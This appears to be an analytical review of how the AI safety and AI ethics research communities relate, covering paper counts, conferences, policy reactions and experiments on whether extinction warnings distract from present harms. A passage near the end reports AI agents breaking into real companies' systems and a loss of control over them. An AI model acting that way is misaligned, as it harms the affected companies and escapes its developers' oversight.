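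The researchers measured how well their scores agreed with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the explanation convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of the changes were surely right, since a person can miss a passage in a long paper. But the higher figures are not an independent test of the model, because the researchers had read its explanations before revising their scores.

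The check is weakest on papers the model may have wrongly classified as disengaged. Even if the humans had agreed with the model on all 100 disengaged papers, a sample of that size couldn't rule out a 3% error rate. That would mean about 100 misclassified papers, compared with 163 in the other three modes combined. So disengagement is certainly the norm, but there could be considerably more than 59 bridging papers, and small differences between the rare modes deserve little weight.

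### What the papers that cross over discuss

The communities cooperated and argued most often over human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that roughly a third of both the bridging and the confronting papers dealt with moral reasoning or with teaching AI systems what people want, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers. In a bridging paper, researchers might take a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, and ask whose preferences it should use. In a confronting paper, they might doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

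The two communities rarely engaged with each other on engineering problems. None of the 91 bridging or confronting papers dealt with robustness, meaning how well a system withstands attacks and unfamiliar inputs, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. That seems a missed opportunity, because fixing a problem that concerns one community can create a problem that concerns the other, and neither will notice if it tests only for its own. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models' predictions against marginalised groups.

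Papers that bridged the two fields still discussed discrimination, which the Pro-Human AI Declaration left out. Almost half of the bridging papers treated discrimination, exclusion or toxic language as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. However, methods for making systems fairer were less common in all three rare modes than among disengaged papers. Authors who addressed both fields tended to mention unfairness as a danger without working on ways to reduce it. There are too few papers to be certain of differences this small.

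### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit based in Paris, exists largely to bring the two communities together. It began in 2024, and its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control. It held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. JD Vance spoke in the same city four days later, so the association can't have been a response to the backlash.

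The speakers came from a wider range of fields and views than the president's background might suggest. The OECD advertised three Nobel laureates: Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to ICT4Peace, a group that took part, the speakers also included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford, who had made the distraction argument in 2016. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* lists both Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who had criticised the pause letter in 2023, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. Before US officials attacked either side, therefore, two well-known critics of the safety community were willing to join its leading figures at a conference.

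Attendance at IASEAI '25 was free but by invitation, and applicants had to send a statement of interest or a proposed talk. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. The association met again from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, as announced in Werner's *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26* (2026). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* counted more than 800 researchers from 65 countries at the Paris meeting.

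The AI ethics community was also visible in 2026, mainly through human rights groups. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms. The panel's speakers included Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Zuzanna Wojciak of WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights.

People from both fields can attend the same conference without working together. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their paper for the association's community, praised the conference but complained that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks, which is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. They proposed joint tracks and workshops that would require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Joint papers by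 people who first met at the conference would be better evidence of cooperation than attendance figures.

### What the research record shows after January 2025

Neither study of the divide compares the periods before and after the backlash. Roytburg and Miller give a single homophily figure, 83.1%, for all six years, and their data lack the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. If collaboration had increased sharply in the second half of 2025, that figure would barely have changed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give July 2025 as their cut-off, although they also cite papers from that October's AIES conference. Much of the 2025 research in both collections began before anyone could have reacted to Vance.

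Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers have become more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Safety researchers may have taken up ethics questions, but the two fields' vocabulary would have converged anyway because both now study language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

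A more recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society), covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML in 2025. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% at the start of the period studied to 6.4% at the end, overtaking the share about ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. The conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers also grew a great deal as safety research expanded.

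Silva found little sign of the fields merging. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 254 papers about race, three described racial harm as a safety problem. The definitions account for some of this gap, because a language model assigned each paper to a single class and discrimination was part of the definition of ethics. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore rarely count as safety. But the definitions don't explain why so few safety papers mentioned race even in passing.

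The paper is hard to classify. Silva argues that the safety movement's political and financial influence draws attention away from present harms, and repeats Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics. Yet Silva did most of the research on a fellowship from Black in AI Safety and Ethics, a group with both fields in its name, so the two fields can evidently share an institution even while people in them disagree.

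Fairness research did not collapse in 2025 either. *Whose fairness?* (2026) surveys 692 papers on bias in AI, including 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. It includes only 32 from 2026 because collection ended before the year was over. Growth had already slowed before Donald Trump returned to office. These counts are worldwide, so output in the United States could have fallen while researchers elsewhere published more.

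### A study that could settle the question

A study of economists shows how to look for such an effect. In early 2025, news reports revealed that US agencies were screening research for words such as "diversity", "equity" and "women". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 economics working papers posted between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists post working papers before peer review, so the posting dates are close to when they wrote the papers. The study compared universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less.

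At the more dependent universities, the chance that a paper used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other universities. The result was similar when Rohner and colleagues used British universities as the comparison. About half of the fall came from papers mainly about one of these subjects, so economists seem to have changed what they studied as well as how they described it. Papers without federal funding also showed a fall, which suggests that people censored themselves. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified individual economists by their own university instead of their whole team's.

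The same design would work for AI, where researchers also post preprints. A study could assign each researcher to safety or ethics using only work from before 2025, then count new collaborations between the fields every few months. Fixing the labels in advance would avoid the circularity in Roytburg and Miller's method. If the backlash drew the communities together, new cross-field collaborations should have grown faster at American universities that depend on federal money than elsewhere, and if it drove them apart, more slowly. AI's rapid progress affected researchers everywhere, so it could not easily explain a difference between those universities and the rest.

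Britain would be a poor comparison this time, because its government took bias off its AI institute's agenda the same month Vance spoke, but Canada might be better. The study would also miss the many safety researchers who work at companies and non-profits that don't depend on federal grants, so it would mainly measure how university researchers responded.

Someone would also have to read the papers. An ethics researcher who wanted to avoid the government's attention might replace "fairness" with "robustness" in an abstract while continuing the same work, and a keyword count would wrongly record this as a move towards safety. Interviews could establish whether new co-authors had sought each other out because of the attacks or because they both needed somebody who understood language models.

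Counting collaborations is more practical than counting bridging papers, which are too rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found about 17 bridging papers per 1,000. With 1,000 papers from before the backlash and 1,000 from after it, the number of bridging papers would have to rise from 17 to about 31 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a large improvement in relations between the communities could go undetected in a sample of that size.

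## Public argument, and experiments on the charge of distraction

Researchers in the two communities seldom discussed each other in papers, but did so more freely in books, interviews and blog posts. After January 2025, ethics critics mostly repeated the charge that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Some safety advocates complained that fairness work had given all AI oversight a partisan reputation. Very few people on either side blamed the other for the backlash. Experiments on the public found no consistent evidence that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms.

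### Reactions to the Paris summit

Safety advocates posted their reactions to the Paris summit of February 2025 within days, which gives a sample of their opinion at the time. They were responding to both Vance's speech and the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the posts in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He called Vance's position "madness", but he was also angry about the declaration, which dealt with jobs, market concentration and linguistic diversity and left out catastrophe. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI governance, had heard beforehand that the text would skip weapons and loss of control "to instead focus on DEI stuff". He said the United States should not sign it, and was proud when it didn't. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, agreed with Vance in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action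 Summit* that AI must stay free of ideological bias. He dismissed the declaration's language on diversity and inclusivity as platitudes, and was also glad that the two governments had not signed.

Eth and Wildeford were also making a distraction argument, that inclusion had taken space that belonged to loss of control. But the negotiations seem to have gone differently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose posts Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the declaration could not mention existential risk, the United Nations or AI's environmental impact because the US government had forbidden it. The French hosts left in "a few things that sounded a bit DEI-y", and the Americans then refused to sign anyway. If he was right, US officials had removed one subject that mattered to the safety community and another that mattered to the ethics community, and the passages on inclusion had displaced neither. Ó hÉigeartaigh,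 who had co-written the 2019 article that called the perceived divide a mistake, objected to both deletions.

In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, approved of part of Vance's speech. He called security "the new safety" and thought it should win support from both parties because it was not ideological. By security he mainly meant protecting AI models and chips from theft. Officials later favoured security work, as he had hoped.

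Kate Crawford, who had made the distraction argument in 2016, welcomed the summit's opening emphasis on sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure. Mowshowitz thought that emphasis missed the point. By the end of the summit, Crawford saw a rupture between "AI accelerationists" and her own public-interest camp, which supported safety as well as labour, sustainability, shared data and oversight. She may not have meant "safety" to include protection against extinction.

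Mowshowitz chose which posts to quote, and Crawford is the only leading ethics critic he included. The sample therefore shows how some prominent safety advocates reacted. Several were more willing to criticise equity language than to defend it. None of the advocates named an ethics researcher as the cause of the trouble.

### Did fairness work give safety a bad name?

Mowshowitz made that accusation two months later, in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He wrote that ethics concerns were "poisoning the well" for concerns about existential risk. He said the word "safety" had become anathema to the administration and many in Congress. In his experience, they would discuss loss of control once somebody had the chance to explain it, but they were hard to reach because they assumed "safety" meant something else.

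Some evidence supports this. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, mocks official guidance that told AI developers and corporate users to consult environmental groups, community members and others about equity and the planet. Ball helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, so at least one person with influence on federal policy objected to mixing the subjects, and the plan separated them much as Mowshowitz's account would predict.

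But fairness work can't explain most of the hostility to safety. Two of Vance's three complaints in Paris had nothing to do with diversity. In February, Mowshowitz himself had blamed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his allies for the administration's views. David Sacks later attacked safety groups over their donors, who had little to do with fairness research. Even if the safety movement had never used the word "equity", it would still have been an obstacle to people who wanted to build AI quickly.

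Another safety-side explanation is that the movement itself was at fault. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical community that raised the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal, and suggests that this made some of the movement's later troubles foreseeable.

Safety advocates gave each other plenty of advice about vocabulary, but little of it directly concerned fairness researchers. In a passage that one of his readers quotes, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht warned that a safety advocate who reappeared in Congress as a security expert would need to explain the difference, and that the answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'". The reader suggested that safety is about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm others might do to us. On that definition, discrimination is a safety problem and is left out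 when people start talking about security instead.

### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

The AI Now Institute renewed the ethics community's main charge in June 2025 with *The AGI Mythology*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities. It claims that the loudest voices on existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It argues that their warnings draw in customers by making flawed products look all-powerful, encourage the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China, and reduce policy to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down.

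AI Now did not blame the safety community for the backlash. Its point about China came closest, because US officials also used the race with China to argue against safety rules. But AI Now described the US government as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, so it saw the change of president as less important than many safety advocates did.

Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the pause letter, and Alex Hanna of DAIR went further in their book *The AI Con*. It came out in 2025, but Eye magazine notes that it went to press in late 2024, so its criticism of "doomers" was not a response to the backlash. They were still making the same case in autumn 2025 in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, where Bender called people who expect AI to destroy the world and people who expect it to save the world "two sides of the same coin". She said that both groups think powerful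 AI is imminent and inevitable, and differ only about the outcome. Hanna added that they are often the same people. Her example was *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. According to KQED's computer-generated transcript, she said that its lead author works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024 and become one of its critics.

Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that experts with no stake in AI companies are as worried as those who have one. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander also notes that the heads of AI companies gave these warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked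 in the industry.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear is a sales technique, but a weaker one to AI Now, which objects to the warnings' effects whether or not people mean them. Alexander's point about company founders also helps his opponents, because if the founders feared AI before they built it, fear did contribute to the race, as Timnit Gebru argued in 2022. Transformer's article also says that "doomer" writing inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

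The charge is harder to sustain for the later boom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and that worries about existential risk grew as a result. It also questions whether more investment must distract people from present harms, since companies have reason to worry about harms that damage their brands. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while praising self-regulation could well distract from present harms. Safety groups, however, mostly asked for binding rules.

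Müller and Spielkamp made a more philosophical argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They said that they took long-term risks seriously and that research on present harms and research on future harms could in theory inform each other. But they objected to longtermists' calculations, in which no present injustice can outweigh even a small chance of extinction. They wrote that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while such methods dominate.

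Müller and Spielkamp also argued that this arithmetic favours risks that are easy to model. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, and a weak democracy might fail to cooperate with others, which might leave humanity unable to handle an existential threat. They considered this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but longtermists have studied it much less. The suggestion is useful because it would give a longtermist a reason to care about discrimination.

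Their account works less well for safety researchers who are not longtermists. They also said that longtermism suited the political activity of the current US administration. That was already doubtful when they wrote it in September 2025, and within weeks Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

### Indifference, and some changes of mind

Ethics critics often did not argue with the safety community. In *Taking on the AI Con*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Bender and Hanna on 22 May 2025, the morning the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws. Hanna called their efforts to educate policymakers "really awful" but was encouraged by the public's response. They put their hopes in unions, data workers, teachers and readers who ask awkward questions about software. Neither mentioned safety groups as possible allies in the fight over the moratorium or as responsible for it. Three days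 earlier DAIR, where Hanna is director of research, had signed Demand Progress's letter alongside Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, but this cooperation evidently did not make the safety community important to Bender and Hanna's account.

Gebru seems to have been as hostile as ever. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Flags Future of Life Institute’s ‘Attacks on Twitter’ Email* (2025) summarises a post from that December in which she accused the institute of "gaslighting" after it sent a mass email complaining of attacks on it. A market-news summary of a social media post is thin evidence, but it fits her other statements about the institute.

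Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has worked on fairness, wrote in a 2025 post quoted by Mowshowitz that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He no longer believed that fear of extinction makes individuals care less about present harms, or that it weakens the ethics coalition in policymaking. Since Biden's 2023 order on AI, he said, the ethics and safety coalitions had often benefited from each other "despite their general unwillingness to work together". But he had reached this view more than a year before he wrote the post, so the backlash cannot have caused it.

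Calls for an alliance also predate the backlash. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, urged "doomers" and "ethicists" to work on the policies they agreed on. In Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a member of the safety community argued that both sides were overlooking the technology industry's campaign against any rules. After the backlash, Brendan Steinhauser (2025) warned in *AI Is the Issue of Our Time—and Big Tech Knows It*, published on the conservative site Townhall, that Silicon Valley's sceptics might lose unless they united. Townhall's readers probably wouldn't have counted DAIR among those sceptics, but Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI signed a letter with DAIR two months later.

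In 2026 the behaviour of AI systems changed the tone more than the government had. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026), Jason Millar, who studies the ethics of AI and robotics, treated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents as a real loss of control. He also criticised the companies and found the statements of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei full of contradictions. Both communities could hold this position. It also answers part of AI Now's argument, since a badly flawed system can still escape its developers' control.

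Rutger Bregman (2026), a Dutch historian who belongs to neither community, described a more complete change of mind in *Yes, you should panic about AI*. He used to agree with critics who called AI "a con", and he thought that young researchers who worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now believes those researchers were right.

The AI Now Institute's position changed less. In November 2026, according to the institute, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real concerns about safety from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She recommended the risk assessment methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems. A safety researcher might accept that recommendation but reject her description of extinction claims as unsubstantiated.

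### What happens when people read about extinction

According to the distraction argument, attention is limited, so people who have just read about AI destroying humanity should care less about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

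Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing similar, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each one was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

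The table shows the difference between people who read about existential risk and the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February 2024, US | 1–5 | +0.28 | Significant |
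| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June 2024, US | 1–5 | +0.25 | Significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February 2024, US | 1–5 | +0.18 | Significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June 2024, US | 1–5 | +0.12 | Not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May 2024, US and UK | 1–10 | +0.36 | Not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June 2024, US | 1–10 | +0.07 | Not significant |
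| Impact of immediate harm | May 2024, US and UK | 1–10 | –0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm | June 2024, US | 1–10 | +0.11 | Not significant |

Reading the headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Five of the six results on immediate harm also went up, where distraction would have lowered them, but only one of those increases was significant after adjustment. In every group in the June experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

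The exception is the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower by almost half a point out of ten, as the distraction argument predicts. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check their earlier results, and this drop did not recur. June's figures are precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the simple average of the two experiments is a drop of about 0.16 points, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

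Mowshowitz called the study "rather definitive", which is too strong. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the ethics community was worried about years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as very worrying, so the ratings didn't force the choice between problems that the distraction argument describes. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which would come closer to such a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the article's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

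The experiments also predate the backlash. By late 2026, readers had seen news of AI agents breaking into real companies' systems. Headlines about loss of control may now have a stronger effect than they did in 2024, when the danger was more speculative.

One reader of Mowshowitz's article pointed out that news about present harms might have the reverse effect and make people worry less about extinction. The experiments could address this, because one group read only about immediate dangers, but the article on the experiments reports statistical tests only for the effects of reading about existential risk. Until somebody publishes the other tests, there is less evidence for some safety advocates' claim that talk of bias distracts people from extinction than there is against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

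The charge persisted after the study. El Louadi repeated it in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), and the science writer Philip Ball did so in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026).

### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which warnings make people want to do something about AI. Warnings about jobs and children were the most effective, and warnings about human extinction the least. Their suggested explanations include that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine rapid exponential growth.

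If warnings of extinction move people so little, they probably aren't drawing many away from other causes. The finding also gives safety groups a reason to campaign on present harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises fellow safety advocates not to open with extinction, and cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. But a safety group that followed the research would talk about work, family life and mental health, and could still leave out discrimination.

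In the survey that Alexander cites, 72% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Support for more safety research therefore extends well beyond the safety community, but the figure doesn't show what those researchers would give up for it.

### Why public attention does not settle the dispute

A person can worry about both extinction and biased software without worrying less about either, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on frontier models has less time for hiring software, and a foundation that funds one cause has less money for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction between individuals and institutions in a review of the evidence. It finds that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding,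 expertise and regulatory attention. The review also discusses work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

Fear of extinction has reached lawmakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace it from the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 to a speech in the European Parliament and to California's SB 1047, which the center helped to draft. The European Commission also appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes such developments as part of a pattern of governments focusing on "future, speculative systems". Its examples include the UK's AI Security Institute, although the institute also works on fraud and child sexual abuse.

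To show displacement, however, critics would need to find a measure against discrimination that lost time, staff or money to one against catastrophe. California's bills of 2025 and the two communities' largely separate donors offer little evidence of this. Britain's renamed institute is the critics' best case, but ministers chose to drop bias from its work, and it's unclear whether anyone in the safety community had asked them to.

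The evidence therefore supports Narayanan's change of mind better for newspaper readers than for governments. The records needed to test it for governments are mostly public. A researcher could count the hours that committees spent on discrimination before and after they took up frontier AI, and check whether the same staff had to cover both.
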